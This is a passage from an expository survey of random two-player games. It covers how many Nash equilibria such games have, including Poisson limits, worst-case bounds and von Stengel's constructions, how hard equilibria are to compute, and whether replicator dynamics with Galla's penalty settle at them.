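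With identical payoffs we can calculate the fluctuations exactly. Two cells in the same row or column cannot both be equilibria. For two cells in different rows and columns, the larger payoff must be the largest of the 4N − 4 payoffs in the two crosses, and the smaller must be the largest in its own cross. Both cells are therefore equilibria with probability 1/((2N − 2)(2N − 1)). Summing over pairs gives a variance of

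N²(N − 1) / (2(2N − 1)²) ≈ N/8.

At N = 100 a typical game has 50 pure equilibria, give or take 3.5. The relative fluctuation is about 0.7/√N, which vanishes for large N.

For negative κ the mean m tends to zero, so almost every large game has no pure equilibrium. The number of pure equilibria is an integer, so its square is at least as large as the number itself, and the mean square is at least m. The variance divided by m² is therefore at least 1/m − 1, and the relative fluctuations diverge as m tends to zero. In zero-sum games with N = 10, the standard deviation is 96 times the mean. Berg and Weigt plotted the mean and the variance against N only for κ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, where the claim holds.

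Rinott and Scarsini proved limit theorems for all three cases in *On the number of pure strategy Nash equilibria in random games*. Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues (2019) summarise the results for Gaussian payoffs in *Pure Nash equilibria and best-response dynamics in random games*. As the games get larger, the number of pure equilibria goes to zero in probability if the correlation is negative. If the correlation is positive, the number grows without bound and its fluctuations follow a bell curve. If the correlation is zero, the number continues to vary from game to game.

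### The Poisson limit

For independent payoffs, the number of pure equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1. This is the usual distribution for the number of rare, nearly independent events. The probability of exactly k pure equilibria tends to e⁻¹/k!:

| Number of pure equilibria | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of large games | 37% | 37% | 18% | 6% | 2% |

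For two players the proof is short. Consider ordered lists of k cells, no two in the same row or column. There are [N(N − 1)…(N − k + 1)]² of them. All k cells are equilibria if X has the right best reply to each of k columns and Y to each of k rows, which has probability N^(−2k). The mean number of lists made up entirely of equilibria is therefore

[ (1 − 1/N)(1 − 2/N)…(1 − (k − 1)/N) ]²,

which tends to 1 for every k. The Poisson distribution with mean 1 is the only one for which all these averages equal 1. The same averages give exact probabilities for finite N. At N = 10, for example, 33 per cent of games have no pure equilibrium, against 37 per cent in the limit.

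Powers (1990), in *Limiting Distributions of the Number of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria*, proved the Poisson limit for any fixed number of players, provided at least two of them have many strategies. Earlier authors had found only the probability that a pure equilibrium exists. Powers credits Goldberg, Goldman and Newman (1968) with the two-player limit of 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent. Dresher (1968), in *Probability of a Pure Equilibrium Point in n-Person Games*, found the same limit for any number of players.

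Pradelski and Tarbush (2025), in *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria*, give a theorem that explains why both Poisson and bell-shaped limits occur. It applies when whether one cell is an equilibrium depends only weakly on nearby cells and not at all on distant ones. The number of equilibria then has a Poisson limit if its mean tends to a constant, and a bell-curve limit if its mean diverges. They apply the theorem to games with many players, each with a limited number of strategies.

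They also show that, for any ε above zero, almost every game with many players and independent payoffs has a pure outcome from which no player can gain more than ε by switching strategy. Two-player games with Gaussian payoffs behave similarly, though the number of such outcomes grows slowly with N. In a 100 × 100 game with independent payoffs, a column has on average about 3.2 entries within half a standard deviation of its largest. The mean number of cells from which neither player can gain more than half a standard deviation is the square of 3.2, or about ten, of which on average only one is an exact equilibrium.

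### Another kind of correlation

Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022), in *Best-response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs*, introduce common interests differently. In each cell, Y's payoff is equal to X's with probability p_c. Otherwise the two payoffs are independent. A cell with equal payoffs is an equilibrium with probability 1/(2N − 1), and any other cell with probability 1/N², so the mean number of pure equilibria is

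p_c N²/(2N − 1) + (1 − p_c).

For large N, the mean number of these equilibria is about p_c N/2, so it grows linearly with N for every positive p_c. Even when only one cell in 5,000 has equal payoffs, the mean is about 2 at N = 10,000, twice the mean for independent payoffs.

The correlation between the two players' payoffs in the coincidence model is exactly p_c, so we can compare the model with a Gaussian game that has κ = p_c. At N = 10,000 and a correlation of 0.1, the coincidence model has about 500 pure equilibria on average, while the Gaussian game has about four.

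The models differ in how a very high payoff for X affects Y's payoff. X's best reply in each column gives X a payoff of about √(2 ln N) in Gaussian units. In the coincidence model, Y receives the same payoff in a fraction p_c of these cells, however large N is. About half of those cells are also Y's best reply in their row, which gives about p_c N/2 equilibria. In the Gaussian model, a high payoff for X raises Y's expected payoff by only κ times as much. For the cell to be an equilibrium, the independent random part of Y's payoff must supply the remaining amount, about (1 − κ)√(2 ln N). This amount grows with N, so a shrinking fraction of the cells are equilibria.

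The correlation coefficient alone therefore does not determine how many pure equilibria a game has, because payoffs with the same correlation can differ in how often their extreme values occur together. Typical mixed equilibria should be much less sensitive to this difference, since each expected payoff is an average over many cells. If Berg and Weigt are right that only the first two moments matter for typical mixed equilibria, the total number of equilibria grows at the same rate in both models when the correlation is the same.

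Mimun and colleagues also prove that almost every large game in their model has close to the average number of pure equilibria, provided that p_c N tends to infinity. They use the second-moment method, which works because two cells in different rows and columns interact only through the two cells where their rows and columns cross. For large N, this makes the mean of the squared number of pure equilibria almost equal to the square of the mean number.

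If Y has far more strategies than X, the number of pure equilibria approaches p_c times the number of rows, which is twice as many per row as in a square game. This is because Y's best payoff in each row is the largest of many numbers. If X receives the same payoff in that cell, there is almost certainly no higher payoff for X among the few other entries in the column.

### What pure equilibria pay

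Berg and Weigt found that, for payoffs of variance one, each player receives about

√(2 ln N − ln ln N)

at a typical pure equilibrium, for any κ above −1. The correlation affects how many cells qualify, but hardly changes the payoff they offer, because a cell has to beat N − 1 rivals for each player whatever κ is.

This payoff increases slowly with N, while the payoff at a typical mixed equilibrium falls like 1/√N. The table compares them at N = 100. The number of mixed equilibria for identical payoffs is a rough estimate because it comes from the annealed growth rate alone.

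| Payoffs | Type of equilibrium | Mean number | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Pure | 1 | 2.51 |
| Independent | Typical mixed | 3 × 10¹¹ | 0.18 |
| Identical | Pure | 50 | 2.74 |
| Identical | Typical mixed | about 5 × 10¹⁵ | 0.23 |

Both players would therefore do more than ten times better at a typical pure equilibrium than at a typical mixed one. But with independent payoffs, more than a third of large games have no pure equilibrium. With identical payoffs there is always at least one, because the largest entry in the table is an equilibrium. At N = 100 that entry averages about 3.85, so the players can gain by coordinating on it rather than on another pure equilibrium.

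## How do random games compare with the worst case, and is an equilibrium easy to find?

A large random N × N game has far fewer equilibria than the maximum possible for that size. If its payoffs are independent, an equilibrium is usually easy to find, because there is almost always one in which each player uses only one or two strategies. The number of equilibria is a poor guide to how hard it is to find one, since some games with a single equilibrium are hard to solve and some with exponentially many are easy.

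### Corners of a polytope

The upper limit on the number of equilibria comes from geometry. As in von Stengel's version of the counting integral, make all payoffs positive and rescale the strategies so that a best reply earns 1. X's strategies are then points of

P = { x : xᵢ ≥ 0 for every row i,  Σᵢ xᵢ bᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every column j }.

P is a polytope, a solid with flat faces, in N-dimensional space. Each face corresponds to one of the 2N inequalities. X does not use row i on a face xᵢ = 0, and column j is a best reply for Y on a face Σᵢ xᵢ bᵢⱼ = 1. Y's strategies form a second polytope Q, built from aᵢⱼ in the same way. Game theorists call P and Q the best-response polytopes.

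In a nondegenerate game, exactly N of the 2N inequalities hold as equalities at each corner of P. At an equilibrium, every strategy of either player is unused or a best reply, so the equalities at x and y must together cover all 2N strategies. Each corner of P can therefore be paired with at most one corner of Q. The number of equilibria is at most the number of corners of P minus one, because the corner x = 0 belongs to the artificial equilibrium.

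For the identity game, P is the cube of all x whose components lie between 0 and 1. It has 2ᴺ corners, each of which fits a corner of Q, so the game has 2ᴺ − 1 equilibria.

Other polytopes have more corners. There are about 4ᴺ ways to choose N of the 2N inequalities, but most choices give a point outside the polytope. McMullen's Upper Bound Theorem of 1970 gives the largest possible number of corners, which for even N is

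(4/3) · C(3N/2, N/2).

In 1997, Keiding used the upper bound theorem for polytopes to bound the number of equilibria in a two-player game with N strategies per player. The bound grows like 2.598ᴺ/√N. For N = 6, the theorem allows at most 112 corners, and hence at most 111 equilibria, because the corner at the origin does not correspond to an equilibrium.

### The Quint–Shubik conjecture

Shubik and Quint (1997) proved in *A Theorem on the Number of Nash Equilibria in a Bimatrix Game* that for every odd number from 1 to 2ᴺ − 1, some N × N game has exactly that many equilibria. They conjectured that no nondegenerate N × N game has more than 2ᴺ − 1. This is true for N up to 3 because the polytopes have at most 2ᴺ corners. For N = 4 the polytopes can have 20 corners, but Keiding, and later McLennan and Park, proved that a nondegenerate game has at most 15 equilibria.

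Von Stengel refuted the conjecture for N = 6 and above in *New maximal numbers of equilibria in bimatrix games* (1999). He took both P and Q from the dual cyclic polytopes, a family with the maximum number of corners. Each corner can be written as a string of 2N zeros and ones, with a 1 for every inequality that holds as an equality. The corners then correspond exactly to the strings with N ones in which every block of ones between two zeros has even length.

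A corner of P fits a corner of Q if swapping its zeros and ones gives a valid string for Q. If we number the faces of Q in the same order as those of P, the blocks of zeros between ones must also have even length, and a 6 × 6 game has only 39 equilibria. Von Stengel instead exchanged the numbers of faces 1 and 2 of Q, of faces 3 and 4, and so on, so more corners fit. For example, swapping zeros and ones turns 0110 into 1001, and exchanging the digits within each pair turns it back into 0110. The 6 × 6 game then has 75 equilibria, 12 more than the identity game. For large N the number grows like (1 + √2)ᴺ/√N, or about 2.414ᴺ/√N.

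Ickstadt and colleagues proved in their 2026 paper on non-square games that no other numbering of the faces gives more equilibria for this pair of 6 × 6 polytopes. They conjecture that no other polytopes give more either. If they are wrong, the maximum for N = 6 is between 77 and 111.

*A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel, 2024) settled the case N = 5 by proving that the maximum is 31. The proof uses the index. Suppose that X's strategies in two equilibria are corners of P joined by an edge. These corners share all but one of their equalities, so the matching corners of Q do too and are also joined by an edge. Following one edge and then the other gives a Lemke–Howson path between the two equilibria, so they have opposite indices. This limits how many corners of P can belong to equilibria. On a triangular face, for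 example, at most two can, because at least two of any three indices are equal.

A 5-dimensional best-response polytope can have up to 42 corners, and there are 159,375 types with that many. Ickstadt and colleagues computed the limit each type places on the number of equilibria and found that none allows more than 31. A separate argument, which also relied on computer searches, let them rule out more than 31 equilibria for polytopes with fewer corners.

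When both players have identical payoffs, the conjecture holds for every N. Quint and Shubik proved this in 2002, according to von Stengel's *Rank-1 Games With Exponentially Many Nash Equilibria* (2012).

### How far random games fall short

The table compares these limits with the mean numbers for random games. The growth factors leave out powers of N. The entry for identical payoffs at N = 6 comes from Roberts's exact formula for Cauchy payoffs, because no exact Gaussian formula exists.

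| N × N game | Equilibria at N = 6 | Growth factor per extra strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Random, zero-sum | 1 | 1 |
| Random, independent payoffs | 3.4 | 1.325 |
| Random, identical payoffs | 10.5 | 1.44 |
| Identity game | 63 | 2 |
| Von Stengel's construction | 75 | 2.414 |
| Upper bound | 111 | 2.598 |

Random games have fewer equilibria than the worst case mainly because few corners of their polytopes pair up to form equilibria, rather than because the polytopes have few corners. This follows from the probabilities behind McLennan's formula. A corner of Q with support size k is a strategy of Y that mixes k columns and has k best replies. There are C(N, k)² ways to choose the columns and the replies, and each choice gives a corner with probability 2^(1−k) Jₖ, where Jₖ is the integral from the exact formula for the mean. For N = 6, summing over k gives about 50 corners on average besides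 y = 0, of which only 3.4 belong to equilibria. For large N, the mean number of corners grows like 2.24ᴺ, not far below the maximum.

The payoff correlation κ has no effect on the average number of corners of either polytope, because P depends only on b and Q only on a. It affects only how many pairs of corners, one from each polytope, give an equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, each polytope still has about 2.24ᴺ corners, but only one pair gives an equilibrium.

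Games near the worst case are extremely rare among random games. For independent payoffs and N = 100, the mean number of equilibria is about 3 × 10¹¹, while the identity game has about 10³⁰. By Markov's inequality, at most one random game in 4 × 10¹⁸ has at least as many equilibria as the identity game.

Games built from cyclic polytopes are also hard to write down. The usual construction starts from points with coordinates (t, t², …, tᴺ). For N = 6 it requires twelve points, and with t = 1, 2, …, 12 their coordinates range from 1 to almost three million. Using sines and cosines instead of powers avoids the huge numbers, but in the small cases Ickstadt and colleagues examined, the number of digits needed still seems to grow in proportion to N. With less precision, the game no longer has the predicted number of equilibria. They call cyclic polytopes "numerically brittle" and consider such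 games unlikely to arise in practice.

The gap is also large when one player has few strategies. Ickstadt and colleagues proved that the maximum number of equilibria in a game with three rows and n columns is 2n + 1 for every n of at least 5. With a million columns, the maximum is 2,000,001, while the mean for random Gaussian payoffs is about nine. The earlier estimate of about six left out equilibria that use only one or two of the rows.

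### Why the count does not settle the difficulty

Computer scientists usually call a problem easy if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of N. Listing all equilibria cannot be easy in this sense because the list can be exponentially long, but this argument does not apply to finding just one.

The identity game has 2ᴺ − 1 equilibria, but we can find one by picking any row and the matching column. A zero-sum game has only one, and linear programming finds it in polynomial time. Savani's *Finding Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games* uses dual cyclic polytopes to construct games that also have a unique equilibrium, but the Lemke–Howson algorithm takes exponentially many steps to find it, whichever strategy it drops first. These games inherit the brittleness of the cyclic polytopes, so they are weak evidence about games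 met in practice.

A more general reason to expect hard cases is that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, as Chen and Deng proved in 2006. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution must exist because it lies at the end of a path with a known start, as with the Lemke–Howson paths. A polynomial-time algorithm for two-player games would give one for every problem in the class, and no such algorithm is known. But this result concerns the worst case, so most games could still be easy.

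### Small supports are enough

Bárány and colleagues proved that an equilibrium is easy to find in most large games with independent Gaussian or uniform payoffs. Their algorithm looks for equilibria in which each player uses one strategy, then two, then three, and so on. It almost always finds one with at most two strategies per player.

The equilibria it finds are very unusual. For independent Gaussian payoffs and a fixed support size k, the exact formula gives a mean of about (π ln N)^(k−1)/k equilibria for large N, or roughly 1.57 ln N when k = 2. At N = 100, the exact mean for k = 2 is 4.9, out of a total of about 3 × 10¹¹ equilibria, most of which use about a third of the strategies.

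Checking every pair of two-strategy supports would take about N⁴/4 tests, but geometry can reduce the number. For any two of X's rows, we can plot each column as a point whose coordinates are Y's payoffs in those rows. As X shifts probability from one row to the other, Y's best reply moves from corner to corner along the upper right part of the convex outline around the points. Two columns can both be best replies to the same mixture only if they are neighbours on this outline.

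The outline of N Gaussian points has only of order √(ln N) corners. An algorithm can trace an outline with h corners in time of order N log h, so doing this for each pair of rows and each pair of columns takes time of order N³ log log N.

It remains to show that a two-strategy equilibrium almost always exists. For this Bárány and colleagues use the second-moment method described earlier. If Z is the number of these equilibria and m its mean, then

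probability that Z = 0 ≤ (m + Δ)/m²,

where Δ adds up the probabilities that two overlapping candidates are both equilibria. A candidate consists of two rows and two columns, and two candidates overlap if they have a row or a column in common. The bound on Δ splits into two cases:

- **Shared rows or shared columns, but not both.** A fraction of order 1/N of all pairs of candidates overlap in this way. The overlap raises the probability that both are equilibria by at most a constant factor, so these pairs contribute at most order m²/N to Δ.
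- **At least one shared row and one shared column.** Only a fraction of order 1/N² of pairs overlap like this, but the effect on each pair is much larger. A given column is a best reply to some mixture of two given rows with a probability of only about √(ln N)/N. If it passes this test in one candidate, it may well pass in the other too. The same goes for the shared row. The joint probability can therefore rise by a factor of order N²/ln N, and these pairs contribute at most order m²/ln N.

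Since m is of order ln N, this gives the bound of order 1/ln N for Gaussian payoffs. For uniform payoffs, it is of order 1/(ln N)². These bounds shrink very slowly, because ln N is only about 14 when N is a million. The algorithm may do much better than the proof guarantees. Bárány and colleagues cite experiments by Porter, Nudelman and Shoham in which this kind of search performed extremely well.

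### Rare failures and win–lose games

An algorithm that is fast on almost every game can still be slow on average. If the search for small supports fails, the fallback is the Lemke–Howson algorithm, whose best known time bound is about 2.598ᴺ steps. To guarantee a polynomial average with this bound, the probability of failure must be at most about 2.598⁻ᴺ, and a bound of order 1/ln N is far too large. Bárány and colleagues asked in 2007 whether random games can be solved in expected polynomial time. In 2025, Collevecchio and colleagues described the question as still unsolved.

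They answered most of it for a simpler model, the random win–lose game. Every payoff is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of all the others. In the easiest case p is at least 0.977/√N. Any cell in which both players get 1 is a pure equilibrium, since neither can do better. The probability that no such cell exists is

(1 − p²)^(N²) ≤ exp(−p²N²) ≤ exp(−0.955N) ≈ 2.598⁻ᴺ,

which is just small enough.

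At the other extreme, p is at most about 0.385/N and almost all payoffs are zero. Some row then has a zero payoff for Y whichever column Y picks, and some column has a zero payoff for X whichever row X picks. That row and column form an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by switching.

Between these extremes, Collevecchio and colleagues look for cycles. They draw an arrow from a row to a column if Y wins in that cell, and from a column to a row if X wins. Suppose a cycle passes through ℓ rows and ℓ columns, and there are no other arrows between those rows and columns. If both players mix evenly over the cycle, each strategy on it wins with probability 1/ℓ. A strategy outside the cycle can do better only if it wins against at least two of the opponent's strategies on the cycle. If no outside strategy does, the even mixture is an equilibrium.

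Searching for such cycles, with lengths that depend on p, works for most of the remaining range. It leaves two gaps, one for p between about 0.385/N and (log N)⁹/N, and the other for p of order 1/√N but below the 0.977/√N needed for pure equilibria.

The result does not carry over to Gaussian payoffs, because win–lose games have many tied payoffs. With p = ½, an average of N²/4 cells give both players the maximum payoff, and each of these cells is a pure equilibrium. A large Gaussian game with independent payoffs often has no pure equilibrium, so an algorithm cannot rely on finding one.

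### Adding noise to a hard game

The search for equilibria with small supports also depends on κ. With a positive correlation, large games almost always have pure equilibria, so the search ends at the first stage. With a negative correlation, small-support equilibria disappear. For any fixed support size, the rough estimate used for pure equilibria gives at most N^(2κ/(1+κ)) equilibria, apart from logarithmic factors. Linear programming can find an equilibrium at κ = −1, but it does not apply between −1 and 0.

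*Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria* (Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues, 2020) uses strongly opposed payoffs to show that randomness does not always make equilibria easy to find. In its model, an adversary picks the game, and independent noise then changes every payoff a little. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng had used this approach, called smoothed analysis, to explain why the simplex algorithm for linear programming is fast in practice despite its exponential worst case. They conjectured that noise would also make equilibria of two-player games easy to find. Boodaghians and colleagues proved that finding one remains PPAD-hard for payoffs between −1 and 1, even when the size of the noise stays constant as the game grows.

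Their construction protects a small hard game from the noise in two steps. They first replace each strategy with a large block of copies. If a player spreads probability over many copies, the noise averages out and the payoffs of the hard game remain. But the game could also have equilibria like those Bárány and colleagues found, in which the players use only a few copies where the noise happens to favor them. To prevent this, Boodaghians and colleagues add a random zero-sum game, which adds a random amount Z to X's payoff in each cell and subtracts it from Y's. Cells that are exceptionally good for X are then exceptionally bad for Y. With high probability, the only equilibria left spread over many strategies, and from any of these an algorithm can quickly recover an approximate equilibrium of the hard game, which is PPAD-hard to find.

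The hard game's payoffs can even be much smaller than the random ones, by a factor that grows as a power of N. A game can therefore look almost entirely random cell by cell and still be hard, because of a faint pattern in the mean payoffs that repeats over many cells. The proof requires enormous games. A block structure with only ten blocks per player would need N = 10¹⁰⁰, so we can conclude little from the theorem about noisy games of ordinary size.

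In Bárány and colleagues' model, every entry of a payoff matrix has the same mean, so there is no such pattern. They noted that their proof relies on equal means and asked whether this assumption was necessary. For small bounded noise, the hardness theorem implies that some restriction on the means is needed, unless every problem in PPAD is easy.

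## Do adapting players reach the equilibria that dominate the count?

Adapting players generally do not reach the equilibria that dominate the count. Under replicator dynamics, a standard model of adaptation, play can settle only at pure equilibria, and nearly all equilibria of a large random game are mixed. Play can settle at a mixed equilibrium if the model penalizes players for concentrating on a few strategies. But when the penalty is large enough for play to settle reliably, only one equilibrium remains.

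### Replicator dynamics

Suppose X and Y are two large populations instead of two people. Each member always plays the same pure strategy against random members of the other population, and the strategies with higher payoffs gain followers. The weight xᵢ is the share of population X that plays row i, scaled as before so that the weights sum to N. It changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (rᵢ − r̄),

where rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ yⱼ is the payoff of row i and r̄ is the average payoff in population X. Y's weights follow the same rule. Strategies that earn more than average spread, and the others decline. Galla notes that the same equations can describe reinforcement learning, in which a player gradually favours whatever has paid well in the past.

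Play is at rest when all the strategies in use within each population earn the same payoff. This condition is weaker than Nash equilibrium. In the 2 × 2 identity game, for example, play is at rest if all of X plays row 1 and all of Y plays column 2. Everyone earns zero, but no better strategy can spread because no one is using one. If a few members of X switch to row 2, they earn more than the rest and multiply. A rest point can withstand such newcomers only if no unused strategy earns more than the average, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

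Being an equilibrium is therefore necessary for stability but not sufficient. At the mixed equilibrium of the identity game, each population splits evenly between its two strategies. If slightly more than half of each population plays its first strategy, that strategy earns more than the second, so it spreads further and play moves away from the equilibrium.

Something similar happens at every mixed equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game. Let ξ and η be small changes in the weights of X's and Y's used strategies. A row's payoff depends only on what Y does, and a column's only on what X does, so to first order

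dξ/dt = Aη,  dη/dt = Bξ,

where the matrices A and B depend on the payoffs and the equilibrium weights. If a disturbance (ξ, η) grows at rate λ, then (ξ, −η) grows at rate −λ. Whenever one disturbance dies out, another grows equally fast. The best possible case is that every λ is imaginary, and disturbances then cycle without dying out. No mixed equilibrium can attract play from all nearby points. A pure equilibrium of a nondegenerate game does, because every unused strategy earns strictly less and declines.

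A rest point where each player uses k strategies is a fully mixed equilibrium of a k × k block. For independent Gaussian payoffs, a block has such an equilibrium with probability 2^(2−2k). Summing over all blocks gives an average of about 2,490 rest points even in a 10 × 10 game. On average, only nine of them are Nash equilibria, and only one of those is pure and therefore attracts play.

### What this means for each correlation

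Whether play settles in an ordinary game depends on its pure equilibria, whose number rises with κ.

In a zero-sum game every λ is imaginary. The strategies outside the equilibrium support die out, and the weights of the others generally keep circling their equilibrium values. When κ is negative but above −1, a large game almost never has a pure equilibrium to attract play, so the populations never stop changing, even though the game has exponentially many equilibria.

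With independent payoffs, most games have at least one attracting equilibrium, but this only implies that players reach it if they start close to it. Players who start by spreading probability over many strategies may take very long to reach it, or never reach it.

When the two players have identical payoffs, their average payoff never falls, so play must converge, and from almost every starting point it ends at a pure equilibrium. At N = 100, the payoff at such an equilibrium is typically more than ten times that at the mixed equilibria that dominate the count, so estimating payoffs from the count would greatly understate how well these players do. Other simple rules also favor pure play. Under best-response dynamics, for example, players take turns switching to their best pure reply, and the process can stop only at a pure equilibrium.

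### A penalty on concentrated play

Galla studied what happens when putting a lot of weight on one strategy reduces its payoff. The payoff of row i becomes

rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ yⱼ − 2u xᵢ,

and Y's payoffs change in the same way. This is equivalent to charging each player u times the sum of its squared weights. In ecology, the penalty represents competition within a species, and Galla calls u the co-operation pressure. At u = 0 we recover the ordinary game. As u goes to infinity, both players spread their weight evenly over all strategies.

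The penalty damps disturbances because a strategy loses payoff as it gains weight, so mixed equilibria can be stable. Any fixed u above zero also eliminates pure equilibria in large games. A pure strategy has weight N, so the penalty lowers its payoff by 2uN, while the largest payoff in a column is only about √(2N ln N) in these units.

To follow the dynamics, Galla replaced the 2N coupled equations with an equation for one representative strategy. For large N, the payoff that a row receives from the opponent consists of Gaussian noise and a feedback term:

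dx/dt = x [ η(t) + κ ∫ G(t, t′) x(t′) dt′ − 2u x − ν(t) ].

The integral covers all earlier times t′. The noise η(t) is the sum of many small payoffs, so its covariance between times t and t′ is the average of y(t)y(t′) over the opponent's strategies. G(t, t′) measures how much the opponent's weight on a strategy at time t responds to a payoff bonus at time t′. The feedback arises in the same way as the term κRx in the counting formula. ν(t) keeps the average weight at one. The statistics of the noise and the response depend on the solution, so they must be found self-consistently.

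### Where the dynamics stops settling

At a rest point the noise is a constant √q z, where z is a standard normal number that differs from strategy to strategy. Writing χ for the total response to a lasting bonus, we get

x = (√q z − ν) / (2u − κχ)  if this is positive, and x = 0 otherwise.

A lasting bonus changes only the weights of used strategies, so χ = p/(2u − κχ), where p is the fraction of strategies in use. Requiring the mean squared weight to equal q gives a second condition. Write M for the average of (z − ν/√q)² over all strategies, with unused ones contributing zero. Then

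(2u − κχ)² = M.

Now give every strategy a small random bonus with variance ε². This changes the used weights, and those changes alter the opponent's payoffs, which disturbs the opponent's weights too. If the changes in weight have mean square V, then

V = p (V + ε²) / (2u − κχ)².

V is finite only while (2u − κχ)² is larger than p. At the point of instability the two are equal, so M = p. This happens only at ν = 0, where half of the z are positive and both M and p are ½. It follows that 2u − κχ and χ are both 1/√2, and the instability occurs at

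u_c = (1 + κ) / (2√2).

The critical penalty is 0 for zero-sum games, 0.35 for independent payoffs and 0.71 for identical ones. The more the players' interests agree, the larger the penalty needed to control the feedback between them. At the transition, the equilibrium uses half of the strategies and has q = π for every κ, as in an ordinary zero-sum game. Larger penalties bring more strategies into use. For independent payoffs and u = 1, solving Galla's equations gives about 96 per cent of strategies in use.

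### The same transition in the count

Galla also extended Berg and Weigt's annealed count to positive u. This mainly changes the feedback in a used strategy's payoff from κRx to (κR − 2u)x. Because a strategy's payoff now depends on its own weight, the determinant also changes and no longer splits into one factor for each player.

The maximum growth rate is positive below u_c and zero above it. For independent payoffs, it falls from 0.28 at u = 0 to zero at u = 0.35. Two separate calculations, one counting equilibria and the other following play over time, give the same transition. Above u_c, the game has one equilibrium and the dynamics settles there. Below u_c, there are exponentially many equilibria and the dynamics is unstable.

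When the players have identical payoffs, their adaptation increases a single function, the common payoff minus both players' penalties, so Galla could apply the replica method to its maximum. This third calculation reproduces the rest-point equations above u_c, and replica symmetry fails at the same u_c.

None of these calculations is rigorous, but for larger penalties uniqueness has a short proof. Suppose that two equilibria differ by d in X's weights and by e in Y's. Combining the best-reply conditions at both equilibria gives

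2u(|d|² + |e|²) ≤ Σᵢⱼ dᵢ (aᵢⱼ + bᵢⱼ) eⱼ.

A standard bound on random matrices shows that, in almost every large game, the right side is at most about √(2(1 + κ)) · (|d|² + |e|²). The inequality therefore fails for any two different equilibria if u is above √((1 + κ)/2). The same bound ensures that replicator dynamics converges to the single equilibrium from any start that uses every strategy. The proof works for u above 0.71 when payoffs are independent, which is twice Galla's threshold, and above 1 when they are identical. Between u_c and these values, uniqueness depends on the non-rigorous theory.

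### How well Galla's checks support the theory

Galla tested the count by enumeration, the dynamics by simulation, and the properties of typical equilibria with the Lemke–Howson algorithm.

The enumeration covered games with up to 20 strategies, and the main comparison averaged over 1,000 games. To save time, Galla used an equivalent model in which one population plays against itself. With the penalty, two players' supports need not have equal sizes, so a two-player game with N = 20 has about a trillion pairs of supports to check, compared with about a million supports in the one-population model. The results are consistent with a growth rate that vanishes near u_c, but the transition is sharp only for infinite N and is hard to locate at N = 20. Finite-size effects are large, and Galla considered a direct quantitative comparison difficult.

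The simulations of the dynamics are more convincing because they are much larger, with 500 strategies in each of the two populations. Galla measured 1/q, which is high when many strategies have substantial weight. Above u_c, the simulations match both the rest-point theory and the equilibria. Below u_c, 1/q in the long-run state of the dynamics differs from its value at typical equilibria, and the fraction of strategies in use behaves similarly.

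The typical equilibria in this comparison came from repeated Lemke–Howson searches in 200 games with 100 strategies in total. They deviate somewhat from the theory, and Galla attributes the deviation to the size of the games, the sampling and the annealed approximation. Such searches may not find typical equilibria, but the annealed theory also predicts the mismatch with the dynamics.

Below u_c, the long-run behaviour depends on κ. When the players have identical payoffs (κ = 1), play still converges, but its endpoint depends on its starting point. When −1 < κ < 1, Galla's simulations show persistent and possibly chaotic fluctuations. The ordinary game (u = 0) lies in this unstable region for every κ above −1, and exactly at the transition when κ = −1.

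### Equilibria that nothing can invade

Ecologists use the generalized Lotka–Volterra model, in which each species limits its own growth and is helped or harmed by all the others. Dividing Galla's payoffs by 2u turns the penalty into this self-limitation and gives the random interactions a strength of σ = 1/(2u). κ becomes the correlation between species i's effect on j and j's effect on i. *Fragile vs robust Multiple Equilibria phases in generalized Lotka-Volterra model* finds that the equilibrium stops being unique at σ = √2/(1 + κ), which is equivalent to Galla's u_c.

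For correlations between 0 and 1, the paper applies the replica method to the Kac–Rice formula to count all rest points and, separately, the uninvadable ones, which correspond to Nash equilibria. Even where only one rest point is uninvadable, there are exponentially many invadable ones, some of which are stable as long as no new species arrives. The dynamics still converges to the uninvadable one, so in this region the Nash condition identifies which rest point is reached.

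Beyond the transition, there are exponentially many uninvadable equilibria. The paper then asks whether any of them is also internally stable, meaning that the species already present return to their previous numbers after a small disturbance. In game terms, this requires the fraction of strategies in use to be below

p = 4u² / (1 + κ)².

For independent payoffs and u = 0.1, an equilibrium can be stable only if it uses at most 4 per cent of the available strategies. Typical equilibria use about 32 per cent at u = 0 and 50 per cent at u_c, so they are far from stable.

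The multiple-equilibria region has two parts:

- **Fragile phase.** Every uninvadable equilibrium is internally unstable. Translated into Galla's variables, this phase covers correlations between 0 and about 0.55 + 0.64u, wherever u is below u_c.
- **Robust phase.** At higher correlations, exponentially many equilibria are both uninvadable and internally stable, but they are not the most numerous ones.

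The quenched and annealed counts agree up to some fraction of species present and differ above it. The boundary between the two phases lies in the range where they agree, so the simpler annealed count is enough to locate it. At the fraction where the counts begin to differ, the equilibria have the properties that the one-equilibrium theory predicts when extended beyond its range. Below Galla's u_c, that theory therefore still describes actual equilibria, but not the typical ones.

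These thresholds should also apply to two-player games with a penalty, since Galla's equations for two equally penalised populations reduce to those for one. They do not apply to pure equilibria at u = 0, whose support fraction tends to zero. At κ = 0.5, for example, the fragile phase extends down to arbitrarily small penalties, but the ordinary game has many pure equilibria that attract play.

The paper does not simulate the dynamics, but it suggests an explanation for earlier simulations with independent interactions, in which a changing minority of species was abundant while the others stayed rare. The ecosystem may move between rest points that are stable among the abundant species until a rare species invades. If the same happens in games, the rest points that players move between are not Nash equilibria, so a count of Nash equilibria would not include them.

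### Do the equilibria at least show where the chaos is?

Yang, La Camera and Mongillo (2025), in *On the relationship between equilibria and dynamics in large, random neuronal networks*, studied a network in which a neuron is silent unless its input exceeds a threshold. A positive input corresponds to a strategy's weight, and a negative input to its payoff shortfall. For large N, the equilibrium equations are the same as in the one-population version of Galla's model with independent payoffs. The transition is again at an interaction strength of √2.

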